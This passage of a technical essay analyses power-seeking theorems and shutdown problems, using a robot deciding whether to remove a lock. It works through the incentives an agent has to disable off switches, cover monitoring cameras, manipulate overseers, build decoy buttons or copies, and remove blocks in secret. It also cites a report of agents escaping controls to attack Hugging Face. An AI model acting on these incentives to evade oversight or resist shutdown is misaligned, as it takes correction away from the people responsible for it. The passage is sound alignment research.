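- Theorem 3: the conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

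Theorem 1 corresponds to a robot that ignores the lock and likes A or B best, since it can remove the lock without losing anything. Theorem 2 corresponds to one that likes C, D or E best, which it can reach only by removing the lock. Theorem 3 corresponds to a robot with a mild preference for leaving the lock on. Suppose A gives 6 and C gives 10, as before, and the robot also gets a bonus at every step while the lock is on. If the robot is very patient, it will still remove the lock as long as the bonus is less than 4.

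Even a weak preference of this kind matters. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, 60 percent of very patient robots remove the lock without a bonus. A bonus of 0.1 reduces that share to 46 percent, and a bonus of 0.5 reduces it to about 10 percent.

To illustrate the model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, weighted by region. It can permanently burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. If it doesn't care about one region and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it does care about the region, it also changes it, leaving at most one zero there and setting or burning the rest.

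Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, for any given utility function, an optimal agent will take a suitable gain if one exists. None of their theorems establishes for how many utility functions such a gain exists. A later post on the power-seeking theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, nevertheless describes the paper as suggesting that the vast majority of utility functions encourage an agent to exert a lot of control over the future. Tarsney also objects that the separate regions and the rules for resources are substantial assumptions about the environment. This objection doesn't defeat the central step, which requires only that having more resources never makes a strategy unavailable.

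### When removal can wait

So far the robot has had only one chance to remove the lock. But an agent that leaves a restriction in place now may still be able to remove it later. Suppose that when the robot is in the hall with the lock on, it has a third action available, which is to remove the lock. This takes one step, and the robot cannot undo it.

A robot that keeps the lock for now can still end up in any of seven states: A or B with the lock on, or any of the five rooms with it off. A robot that removes the lock immediately can reach only the last five. If the robot is perfectly patient, it loses nothing by keeping the lock for now, whatever its goal. Removing the lock immediately is a mistake for two-sevenths of the reward functions in each orbit where all states have distinct rewards, namely those that rank A or B with the lock on highest. Keeping the lock also gives the robot more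 POWER, 7/8 compared with 5/6 when rewards are uniformly distributed. If the robot's reward doesn't depend on whether the lock is on, both choices are equally good.

Keeping options open is therefore now a reason not to remove the lock right away, just as Turner and colleagues expect a robot not to break a vase immediately.

An impatient robot may still have a reason to remove the lock at once. With the earlier rewards and γ = 0.9, doing so and going to C brings a total of 81, while waiting one step first brings 72.9. This loss comes from reaching C later, not from having fewer options, and as a fraction of the total it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. When the choice was final, by contrast, a robot that kept the lock and settled for A lost 4 at every step, however patient it was.

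The theorems don't determine when the robot should remove the lock. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply in either direction, because the routes through the unlocked hall are one step longer if the robot first keeps the lock on. The two actions also don't lead to separate sets of rooms, since the robot can reach the same five unlocked rooms after either one. Theorem 6.13 implies that a perfectly patient robot tends to end up with the lock off, but under average reward, removing the lock after a thousand steps is as good as removing it now. *From single choice to successive choices* points out that the results concern a single choice.

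A robot can wait without losing anything only if the opportunity lasts. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone will weld the door shut in the meantime, a patient robot that wants C expects to lose 0.4 per step by waiting, a tenth of the difference between C and A. The extra options then give it a reason to act now. So an agent's reason to remove a restriction early depends on its expectations about what will happen to the restriction, which aren't part of its goal.

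If the robot can also put the lock back, the state of the lock hardly affects its POWER. Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.5 that when an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, compared with 1/6 when the choice was final.

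### Which environments the theorems cover

In online discussions of the theorems, one critic argued that they cover far fewer environments than readers would assume. The critic said they don't apply where an agent can take a reversible action, may not apply where it can move in circles, and generally don't apply where outcomes depend on chance. Turner disagreed with most of this, pointing to the examples of Pac-Man, the vase and agents that people can shut down. But he accepted that the paper needed to explain more clearly when the results apply to particular actions, which the published version does with its fork in the road.

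The objection about reversible actions is too broad as stated but largely right for restrictions. The part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER requires only that the agent cannot return after taking the action that leaves it fewer options. It may be able to return after the other action. The part about which action is optimal requires more. If the agent can return and the same state offers a third action, the agent can reach that action's results either directly or by a detour, which the proposition doesn't allow. A fork in the road is also impossible, because an agent that can return after one action can still reach everything beyond the other. Keeping a lock is reversible in this sense if the robot can remove it later.

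The critic's example was a one-way street. At each position a car can stay or drive on, and the last position represents shutdown. Staying keeps more options open, but most reward functions make it best to drive on from most positions. Turner replied that most perfectly patient cars still end up somewhere other than the last position, as the theorems predict. Both are right. If there are five positions with different rewards, a perfectly patient car should leave the first in four-fifths of the orbit but go all the way to the last in only one-fifth. Agents can therefore tend to avoid one particular end state without tending to preserve options at every step.

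Cycles are less of a problem, since the small environment that Turner and colleagues use to illustrate Proposition 6.9 contains cycles and meets all the proposition's conditions. They can still cause difficulty because a copy must preserve the share of time spent in each state, so a loop of three states can only match another loop of three. If the smaller set of options includes such a loop and the larger set doesn't, there is no copy. This can't happen with the on/off model and a final choice, because every loop the agent can follow under the restriction has a counterpart without it.

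The objection about chance is the most serious for the general theory. In a version of Pac-Man where the ghosts move at random, running into a ghost always leads to one particular "game over" state. If Pac-Man survives, no plan can guarantee which state he will end up in, because the ghosts' positions are part of the state. A certain outcome cannot match a mixture of outcomes, so the shutdown-avoidance result doesn't apply, even though surviving still seems to leave Pac-Man with more options.

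The on/off model avoids this problem too, as long as removal itself is certain to work. The ghosts move in the same way whether the restriction is on or off, so the probabilities match exactly. But suppose the attempt to remove the lock fails one time in ten, and the robot can't try again. Removal then leads to a mixture of the two halls, and the copy condition fails. The conclusion doesn't change, however. A perfectly patient robot that tries to remove the lock expects

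0.9 × (best with lock off) + 0.1 × (best with lock on),

which is more than the best with the lock on exactly when the best with the lock off is higher. Trying is therefore still optimal for 5/7 of each orbit of distinct rewards, and it never hurts a robot that ignores the lock. The theorems give sufficient conditions, and a tendency can exist where those conditions fail.

Another dispute was about how to describe the environment. Suppose the state includes a complete record of the agent's actions, and every state before the end offers the same number of actions. A lock then doesn't reduce the number of states the agent can reach, because pushing against a locked door leads to a new state whose record includes the push. The branches after keeping and removing the lock have the same shape, so no orbit has a majority of reward functions that favour one over the other. Turner agreed that the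 tendency disappears for goals defined over such records, since it is easy to write a reward function that favours any sequence of actions. He expected the goals that people give agents to have more structure. If the reward function ignores the record, adding the record makes no difference, and a robot that wants C still needs the door open. So whether a restriction "takes options away" in the theorems' sense depends on which differences between outcomes might affect the agent's reward.

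### Planners that make mistakes

All these arguments assume that the agent chooses well from the larger set. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example where more options don't help an agent with limited knowledge. The agent can go left, where two end states are both easy to reach, or right, where there are three. Two of the three each require one specific action out of an enormous number, which the agent is extremely unlikely to find by trial and error. The right side has more POWER by the original definition. But with uniform rewards, an agent that hasn't found those two actions can expect a reward of 2/3 per step on the left and only 1/2 on the right.

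A planner can also be worse off with more options because some of them are dangerous. Suppose that room D has a reward of −100 instead of 0, and that a very patient robot enters the best available room four times out of five but otherwise picks an available room at random. With the lock on, it averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 per step. With the lock off, it can reach C but sometimes enters D, so it averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15.6) = 4.88. The robot does better with the lock on, even though an optimal agent with the same goal would remove it. If the robot's planning improves until it picks at random less than about one time in six, it does better with the lock off.

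## Restrictions that do not have the form the theorems need

The lock fits the theorems because it changes where the robot's actions lead. Many restrictions work differently, and removing one doesn't necessarily let the agent reach any new states.

| Restriction | What it changes | What the agent can reach after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | where actions lead | everything it could reach before, and more |
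| Instruction | nothing in the model, unless someone enforces it | the same as before |
| Limit on which policies count | which policies the agent may choose from | undefined, unless the model includes an act of removal |
| Penalty | the reward of particular states | the same as before |
| Off switch that someone may press | the chance of shutdown | a certain outcome in place of a gamble |

### Instructions

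Suppose the door has no lock, and a manager tells the robot to stay out of rooms C, D and E. The robot can still enter any of the five rooms, as it could before. Turner and colleagues define an agent's options by states, actions and transition probabilities, and the instruction changes none of these.

If the rooms all have different rewards, a perfectly patient robot likes a forbidden room best in three-fifths of each orbit, but only because the manager forbade three of the five rooms. If the manager forbids only C, the robot likes a permitted room best in four-fifths of each orbit, and the same theorem implies that it obeys in most of each orbit.

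Disobeying an instruction is also different from removing it. Suppose the robot can delete the manager's message before it enters the hall, and the states record whether it did. It can reach the same five rooms just as quickly either way, so its options after deleting the message and after keeping it are copies of each other. Proposition 6.9 then applies in both directions, so in every orbit exactly as many reward functions favour deleting the message as favour keeping it.

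An instruction affects what the agent does when someone enforces it or when the agent wants to obey. If the manager carries the robot out of C, D or E every time it goes in, the robot can't stay there, and the instruction works like the lock. If the manager notices only some of the time, a robot that disobeys might be carried out or might get to stay. If the robot wants to do what people tell it, the instruction lowers the reward of the forbidden rooms and so acts as a kind of penalty.

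### Limits on which policies count

A designer can also restrict an agent by ruling out some of its policies. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a constrained MDP as one in which the agent maximises reward while satisfying certain constraints. A typical constraint caps the expected amount of something harmful.

Suppose the robot's chance of ending up in C, D or E must not exceed 10 percent. With the earlier rewards, a perfectly patient robot does best by entering C one time in ten and A otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 per step. Without the ceiling it would get 10. (The best policy here picks its action at random, so it isn't even among the policies that the theorems consider, which choose one fixed action in each state.)

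The robot would therefore do better without the ceiling but can't remove it, because the ceiling isn't a state of the environment and no action changes it. We can compare the problem with the ceiling to the problem without it, but the theorems about removal compare two actions within a single problem.

We have to add a removal action, which we can do by storing the ceiling in a file that the robot can edit. If the ceiling still applies after the robot edits the file, then a plan to edit the file and go to C breaks the limit like any other plan to go to C, and the robot gains nothing by editing. If the ceiling applies only while the file is intact, the same plan is allowed and brings 10. The file then works like the lock, because the robot can still do after editing whatever it could do under the ceiling.

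So whether an agent has a reason to remove such a limit depends on how its designers enforce it, and the constrained MDP leaves enforcement out. Turner and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty, that we can't assume designers know all the constraints they need.

### Penalties

A penalty leaves every room open but makes some of them worth less. If the robot loses 5 per step in C, D or E, room C is worth 5 instead of 10, so a perfectly patient robot goes to A, which is still worth 6.

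The effect of removing the penalty depends on where the penalty is. If it is part of the robot's own goal, deleting it would lead the robot to choose C later. But the robot evaluates that plan with its current goal, under which C is worth only 5, so it does better by keeping the penalty.

Suppose instead that the penalty comes from a camera above the door, and that the robot's goal is to maximise the signal it receives. Covering the camera raises the value of C from 5 to 10. If covering the camera doesn't itself reduce the signal, a perfectly patient robot gains from it whenever the best room is behind the door. With randomly drawn rewards, the probability of this is 3/5, the same as for the lock, although covering the camera opens no rooms. So an agent can have a reason to remove a restriction that takes away none of its options.

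Penalties also cause a problem for counting over orbits, because a penalty stays on particular states when the rewards are rearranged. The five room rewards 6, 2, 10, 0 and 4 can be arranged among the rooms in 120 ways, with the penalty always on C, D and E. The best room is behind the door in 72 of these arrangements without a penalty, 36 with a penalty of 5, 12 with a penalty of 7, and none with a penalty of 9.

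The theorem about where patient agents end up still holds for the full orbit, in which three-fifths of the reward functions favour a room behind the door. But reshuffling the totals moves the penalty along with the rewards, so the full orbit includes many functions that penalise A or B, which the designer never intended. If we count only the functions the designer intended, the theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* no longer guarantees a majority, because it requires the reshuffled functions to be among those we count. For example, swapping the totals of A and C would give A a value of 5, which no arrangement of the original rewards does.

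### Penalising changes in ability

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which *Conservative Agency* introduced, is a penalty aimed at the tendency that the theorems describe. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total the agent could collect on auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s now. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

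penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The agent then maximises its main reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, so that the scaled penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The auxiliary rewards play much the same role here as the distribution of reward functions does in POWER. An action that makes the agent better at pursuing many goals incurs a penalty for doing so. Because the penalty depends on the environment, it stays on the same actions when we permute the agent's main reward, so the result that most reward functions favor removing the lock need not carry over.

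Turner and colleagues use an example to explain why they penalise gains in ability as well as losses. In it, an agent expects people to shut it down if it does nothing. Shutdown would leave it unable to pursue any of the auxiliary goals, so hiding from its operators raises its ability compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

The penalty can still be too small. Suppose that the robot makes its final choice about the lock outside the hall, that doing nothing keeps the lock on, and that there are many auxiliary rewards, which are uniform between 0 and 1 and do not depend on the lock. As the robot becomes more patient, the scaled penalty for removing the lock approaches λ × (5/6 − 2/3) ÷ (2/3), or λ/4. The robot incurs this penalty once, but going to C instead of A brings 4 more at every step, so for any fixed λ, a sufficiently patient robot will remove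 the lock. In the experiments in *Conservative Agency*, by contrast, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which ended the episode, so the penalty and the reward were of similar size. With λ above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal.

One of those experiments tested an off switch. The agent moves around a small grid, and the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the best result is for the agent to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal. The version of AUP that learned by trial and error disabled the switch.

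The penalty for disabling the switch is small because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, and an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal would do so. Doing nothing therefore hardly reduces its measured ability. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is switched on, disabling the switch now incurs a penalty of only 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount rate in the experiments. Turner and colleagues propose using a model of the environment to compare acting once and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still running in the first case and shut down in the second, so the penalty is large.

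*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three further limitations of the original method. The method requires computing the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and doesn't guarantee how often the agent will violate that target. Turner, whose dissertation presents AUP alongside the power-seeking theorems, doesn't claim to have a method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

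### An off switch that someone may press

The shutdown results concern an agent that can either enter shutdown or avoid it. In practice, an agent that leaves its off switch alone faces only some chance, g, that a person will press it. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it shuts down with probability g and otherwise goes into the hall, where all five rooms are open. If it disables the switch, it always goes into the hall.

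The copy condition fails here for the same reason as in Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts. If a perfectly patient robot leaves the switch alone, each of its options is a gamble, such as shutdown with probability g and room C with probability 1 − g, whereas if it disables the switch, each option is a single room. Neither set of options contains a copy of the other unless the environment offers another gamble with the same odds.

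We can nevertheless compare the two actions directly. Let V(on) be the value of continuing and V(off) the value of shutdown, and suppose that the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch and that its reward doesn't depend on whether the switch works. Leaving the switch alone is worth g × V(off) + (1 − g) × V(on), and disabling it is worth V(on). The gain from disabling it is the difference:

g × [V(on) − V(off)]

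For any g above 0, the gain is positive exactly when the robot would rather continue than shut down. If shutdown and the five rooms all have different rewards, a perfectly patient robot prefers some room to shutdown for five-sixths of the reward functions in each orbit. Disabling the switch is therefore best for that same five-sixths, whether the chance of a press is 90 percent or 1 percent.

The size of the gain does depend on g. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, continuing is worth 5/6 on average and shutdown 1/2, so disabling the switch gains an average of g/3 per step. If the chance of a press is 1 percent, the gain is about 0.003, and even a small penalty for tampering would outweigh it. The majority claim still holds when a press is unlikely, but the gain may be tiny.

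### Correction instead of shutdown

People may want to redirect an agent without shutting it down. Turner (2021), in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, models this with an agent that can move among three positions for ten steps and is rewarded only for its final position. At the first step, people will replace the agent's policy with one that goes to a position they have chosen, unless the agent takes an action called "disable", after which it can move freely.

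Suppose the agent's reward depends only on its final position. If the three rewards differ, the chosen position has the highest reward in one-third of the orbit, and accepting correction is optimal only in that third. Even then, the agent could do equally well by disabling correction and going to the same position itself. Turner calls an agent weakly corrigible if accepting correction is among its best choices, and strictly corrigible if disabling correction is never among them. Strict corrigibility is impossible when reward depends only on final position.

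If the reward can also depend on whether people corrected the agent, strict corrigibility becomes possible but is still uncommon. It requires the corrected position to be worth more than all three uncorrected ones. When the rewards are distinct, this is true for a quarter of each orbit.

People would usually want an agent to accept correction towards any position, since they may change their minds. When the reward depends only on position, the agent is weakly corrigible in every direction only if all positions are worth the same to it, and so it has no goal. When the reward can depend on correction, the designer could make every corrected position worth more than every uncorrected one. But an agent with that reward will manipulate people into correcting it if it can and they would otherwise leave it alone.

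A commenter proposed adjusting the rewards so that the agent values being corrected and being left alone equally. Turner replied that the agent would then have no positive reason to manipulate people, but doing so would still be among its best choices. The post describes AUP as a partial solution because its penalty changes with the environment. If people shut the agent down by default, AUP penalises avoiding shutdown. If they don't, it gives the agent no incentive to shut itself down. Turner says this works only in a somewhat narrow range of situations, where doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown.

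In a 2023 note, Turner stood by the post's technical claims but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal.

### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a similar two-sided result without reward functions. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

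Thornley's agent has three actions. If it chooses Leave, it expects someone to press the button with probability g. If it chooses Prevent, the probability falls to f, and if it chooses Cause, it rises to h. The actions affect only these probabilities, and not what happens after a press or in its absence. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Option Set Independence: its preference between two gambles does not depend on which other gambles are available.
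2. Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do next after each possible action, and judges its actions by those predictions.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it does not care whether it tried to influence the button, if everything else is the same.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: it does not care if probability moves between two gambles that it regards as equally good.
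5. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers a press will reliably choose Cause. The agent doesn't care about the attempt itself, so the three actions differ only in the chance of a press, and by Better Chances it picks the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely. For an agent with numerical values, Prevent is worth (g − f) × [V(on) − V(off)] more than Leave, which is the formula for the off switch when disabling it is not certain to work. Thornley's result also covers agents that don't assign numbers to outcomes or can't compare every pair of them.

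The theorem is about what a single agent prefers. It doesn't involve counting goals, so it doesn't need the copy condition, and it holds for any probabilities with f < g < h. But it gives no reason to expect that most agents prefer to keep running.

Thornley's second theorem partly addresses how common such preferences are. It adds the assumption of Completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two gambles. For example, an agent might have the task of discovering facts, and be able to discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short or a long run. If it always prefers more facts in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of them. An agent that makes fine distinctions will therefore often care whether someone presses the button, but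 the theorem does not establish whether it will want to shut down or continue.

A third theorem concerns agents that must give something up to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. If it also sees no value in an extra step without discoveries, it will give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 later. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Thornley therefore doubts that having to give something up is enough to keep a useful agent from tampering with the button.

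### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but argues that it leaves out how an agent responds to a request, which matters most when people want to stop a dangerous system. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something unpleasant off the ground than leave it, but drops it when asked. The request changes the dog's preference, whereas Thornley's agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down.

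Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a person may make such a request. The request makes the robot expect a press, and may also lead it to infer that something will go badly wrong if it continues. Suppose that continuing is normally worth 10 to the robot, shutdown 0, and a disaster −100. If the robot now gives the disaster a probability q, continuing has an expected value of 10 − 110q, which is negative once q exceeds about 9 percent. Thornley's assumptions can all still hold, but the theorem then implies that the robot will try to bring about the press. The off-switch game, in which a robot treats a person's decision as evidence about its own goal, relies on the same idea.

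A request also changes the agent's options, because trying to prevent a press, which was simply one of three actions, now means going against what someone has asked. According to Thorstad, an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between complying and evading, even if everything that follows is the same. The third assumption, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, would then be false.

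Thornley doubts that we could rely on an agent's dislike of tampering. Suppose we train an agent by giving it less reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, until it stops doing so. It might have learned a general aversion to tampering, or only an aversion to blocking people's way. In the second case, it could still hide behaviour that people would object to, argue misleadingly against pressing the button, make threats, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. If we trained against each of these, we would have the same doubt about methods that nobody has thought of, and by the third theorem a patient agent may be willing to give up a lot to find one. The aversion might also be strong enough during training but too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

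Thorstad replies that we would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. The difficulty of building an agent that always does what people want does not show that it would be this indifferent to them. Thorstad grants that someone could assume the agent would be this indifferent, or badly confused about what people want, but asks them to defend that assumption.

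Thorstad's reply is strongest for the case it addresses, an urgent shutdown request meant to prevent a catastrophe. A request to shut down for routine maintenance or replacement gives the agent little reason to expect a disaster, so its response depends mostly on whether its goals make it care about the request itself.

A request can even strengthen an agent's incentive to disable the switch if the agent doesn't care about the request. Suppose the robot values only its own deliveries and learns nothing from the request except that a press has become more likely. If the probability of a press, g, rises from 5 to 90 percent, while continuing is still worth 10 per step and shutdown 0, the gain from disabling the switch rises from 0.5 to 9 per step.

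## What an agent can lose by removing a restriction

In most of the examples so far, the robot could remove the lock without spending time or resources, and nobody reacted. In practice, removing a restriction can take time or resources, provoke people, or prevent the agent from learning from their decisions.

### Costs and delay

In this example, the perfectly patient robot again decides once, outside the hall, whether to remove the lock, and it doesn't care about the lock itself. The five rooms have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, so on average the better of the two open rooms is worth 2/3 per step and the best of all five is worth 5/6. But removing the lock now damages the robot, so that it earns c less at every later step.

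Removal then pays only if the best locked room beats the best open room by more than c. The best of the three locked rooms has density 3y² at the value y, and both open rooms fall below y − c with probability (y − c)². Integrating the product from c to 1 gives the share of goals for which removal pays:

3[(1 − c⁵)/5 − c(1 − c⁴)/2 + c²(1 − c³)/3]

When removing the lock carries no penalty (c = 0), 60 percent of robots do better by removing it and the other 40 percent are indifferent. With even a tiny penalty, those 40 percent do better by keeping the lock. The share that does better by removing it falls to 50 percent near c = 0.07, 34 percent at 0.2 and 10 percent at 0.5.

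Removing the lock still helps on average across goals until c reaches 1/6 (about 0.17), but by then it helps for only 38 percent of goals. When c is between 0.07 and 0.17, removing the lock raises the average but is the wrong choice for most goals. The trade-school example has the same kind of gap, which Turner and colleagues describe as the difference between a mean and a median.

A one-time loss matters less the more patient the robot is. The table shows the share of goals for which removing the restriction is worthwhile if the robot loses 10 units of reward once, which is ten times the largest reward possible in a single step, and if removal instead delays the robot by ten steps.

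| Discount rate | One-off cost of 10 | Delay of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0% | 7% |
| γ = 0.99 | 46% | 49% |
| γ = 0.999 | 59% | 59% |
| Average reward | 60% | 60% |

In the delay column, a delay of k steps multiplies the value of every room by γᵏ, and the share is 0.6 × γ²ᵏ.

In the last row, neither the lost reward nor the delay has any effect, because a loss that ends after finitely many steps doesn't change the long-run average. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown-avoidance result for agents that maximize this average, so it holds however much effort avoiding shutdown takes, provided the effort ends at some point. They leave the connection to agents that are almost perfectly patient for future work. If a robot has something to gain, a high enough γ makes the gain outweigh the one-off loss, but how high depends on the size of the gain. A robot that would get only 0.001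 more reward per step needs a γ of about 0.9999 to make up for a loss of 10.

### People who respond

People may notice that an agent has removed a restriction and shut it down. Suppose that this happens with probability q, and that the reward for being shut down is another independent draw between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. A perfectly patient robot that removes the lock then gets

(1 − q) × 5/6 + q × 1/2

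on average. This equals the 2/3 it would get by keeping the lock when q = 1/2, so on average removal pays unless people catch the robot more than half the time.

That threshold is high because the calculation treats shutdown as one more room, which some robots value most. A delivery robot probably gains nothing from being shut down. If shutdown is worth 0, the average gain from removing the restriction falls to zero at q = 1/5. The share of goals for which removal is beneficial is 0.6 × (1 − q)², which drops below half once q exceeds about 9 percent.

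Whether the threat of shutdown deters an agent also depends on what the agent keeps by complying. With the earlier rewards of 6 for room A, 10 for room C and 0 for shutdown, a patient robot removes the lock if q is below 40 percent. If people will switch it off half the time even when it leaves the lock alone, complying is worth only 3, and the robot removes the lock if q is below 70 percent. If they are certain to switch it off anyway, complying is worth 0, so the robot loses nothing by removing the lock.

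In practice, q depends on what people can detect and stop. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a strong AI system that runs across many computers can't be turned off by pulling a single plug. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

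People can also reward a robot for leaving a restriction in place. Suppose that if a robot leaves the lock alone for a while, people give it a key to C, D and E, and to two further rooms, F and G, that it could never open by itself. Keeping the lock then leads to seven rooms and removing it leads to five, so the argument from keeping options open favours keeping the lock. For a perfectly patient robot, keeping it is at least as good for every goal that ignores the lock, and strictly better for the two-sevenths of those goals that rank F or G first.

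The result is less clear if the manager might not hand over the key. Let r be the chance that she does, and suppose the robot can't remove the lock later. On average, keeping the lock is better if r is above 4/5. But any robot that likes C, D or E best, which is true for three-sevenths of goals, does better by removing the lock unless it is certain to get the key. So when r is just below 1, keeping the lock is better on average even though removing it is better for more goals. If the robot can still remove the lock after the manager breaks her word, a patient robot loses nothing by waiting, so it may cooperate for a long time and then remove the lock.

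### When an extra option hurts

Assuming a fixed probability of being caught means modeling people as part of the environment, like the weather. But real people can predict what the agent will do and act on that prediction, so having an option can harm the agent even if it never gets to use it.

Suppose the manager wants the robot to stay out of room C and can refuse to let it into the building. If the robot can't open the lock, she lets it in and it earns 6 per step in A. If she knows that it can, she expects it to go to C, so she leaves it outside, where it earns nothing. Promising to stay in A doesn't help, because once inside, the robot would do better by breaking the promise. So the robot is better off if it can't open the lock. The argument that having more options is never worse assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour in response.

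The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment, or deliberately giving up options, a central theme in the study of bargaining. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits his 1960 work with highlighting a related point, that information can have negative value in strategic interactions. The paper gives an example with an AI that tries to help. A hidden state is A or B with equal probability. A defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and at the same time an attacker chooses L or R. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

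| Defender | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, the defender should decline to guess, because a wrong guess would lower its payoff so much. The attacker expects this and chooses R, so the defender gets 3. If an AI knows the state and can privately tell the defender, the defender then does better by guessing it, whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows that the AI will help and chooses L, so the defender gets only 2. The AI could avoid this by staying silent, but nobody would believe that it will, because once it has seen the state it does better by sharing it.

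A restriction can solve the problem. Suppose someone blocks the AI from contacting the defender, and the AI's payoff is the same as the defender's. If the attacker knows the block is in place, the AI and the defender each get 3. If the AI removes the block openly, they each get 2. If it removes the block in secret, the attacker still chooses R, and the AI and the defender each get 4. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the block only if the attacker would find out about its removal.

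The block also has to be credible. The attacker chooses R only if it thinks the block is more likely than not to be working. If it doubts this and chooses L, a defender whose AI is blocked gets 1, the lowest payoff except for that of a wrong guess. An agent that depends on other people's trust can therefore benefit from a restriction that those people can check and the agent cannot undo.

### Shutdown as information

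The agents in the power-seeking theorems know their reward functions, so being switched off teaches them nothing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants what a particular person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has a plan whose value to the person is U, which may be negative. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot has three choices:

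- carry out the plan at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means proposing the plan and leaving the person free to switch it off.

A rational person switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot can get by acting alone or switching itself off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly best.

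Suppose U is normally distributed with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. Acting alone is worth 0.2 on average. Deferring is worth about 0.51, because the person blocks the 42 percent of cases in which the plan would do harm. The gain of 0.31 is the average harm the person prevents.

The robot gains from deferring only if the person's choice is related to U. If the person switched it off at random, deferring would be worth only some fraction of the plan's average value, and the robot could always do as well or better by choosing for itself. The off switch in the previous section worked this way, and an agent that preferred to continue gained by disabling it.

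Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why this effect doesn't appear in the standard model. In an MDP, an agent that is unsure of its reward function can act as if the average of the possible reward functions were the correct one, as long as it can't learn more about which one is correct. That assumption fails when a person who knows the correct reward function controls the off switch, because the agent can learn from whether the person uses it.

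### How reliable the overseer must be

Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose that the person's verdict is reversed at random with probability p, so that they sometimes block good plans and approve bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.51 − 0.81p, and it stops paying when p is about 0.38. In general, for a robot that would otherwise act, the threshold is

average harm a faultless overseer would prevent ÷ average size of U, ignoring its sign.

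A confident robot needs a much better overseer for deferring to be worthwhile. If the mean of U is 2 instead of 0.2, a faultless overseer improves the average by less than 0.01, and the robot expects to do worse by deferring once p exceeds about 0.4 percent. This follows from the robot's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model errors differently. Their overseer rarely errs when a lot is at stake, and approves the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1 and the same distribution for U (mean 0.2), this overseer gives the wrong verdict about 32 percent of the time. Deferring is still worth 0.31, compared with 0.24 if the same proportion of verdicts were reversed at random. For normally distributed U with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from deferring is

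σ² × (average rate at which approval becomes more likely as U rises) − |μ| × (chance that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess).

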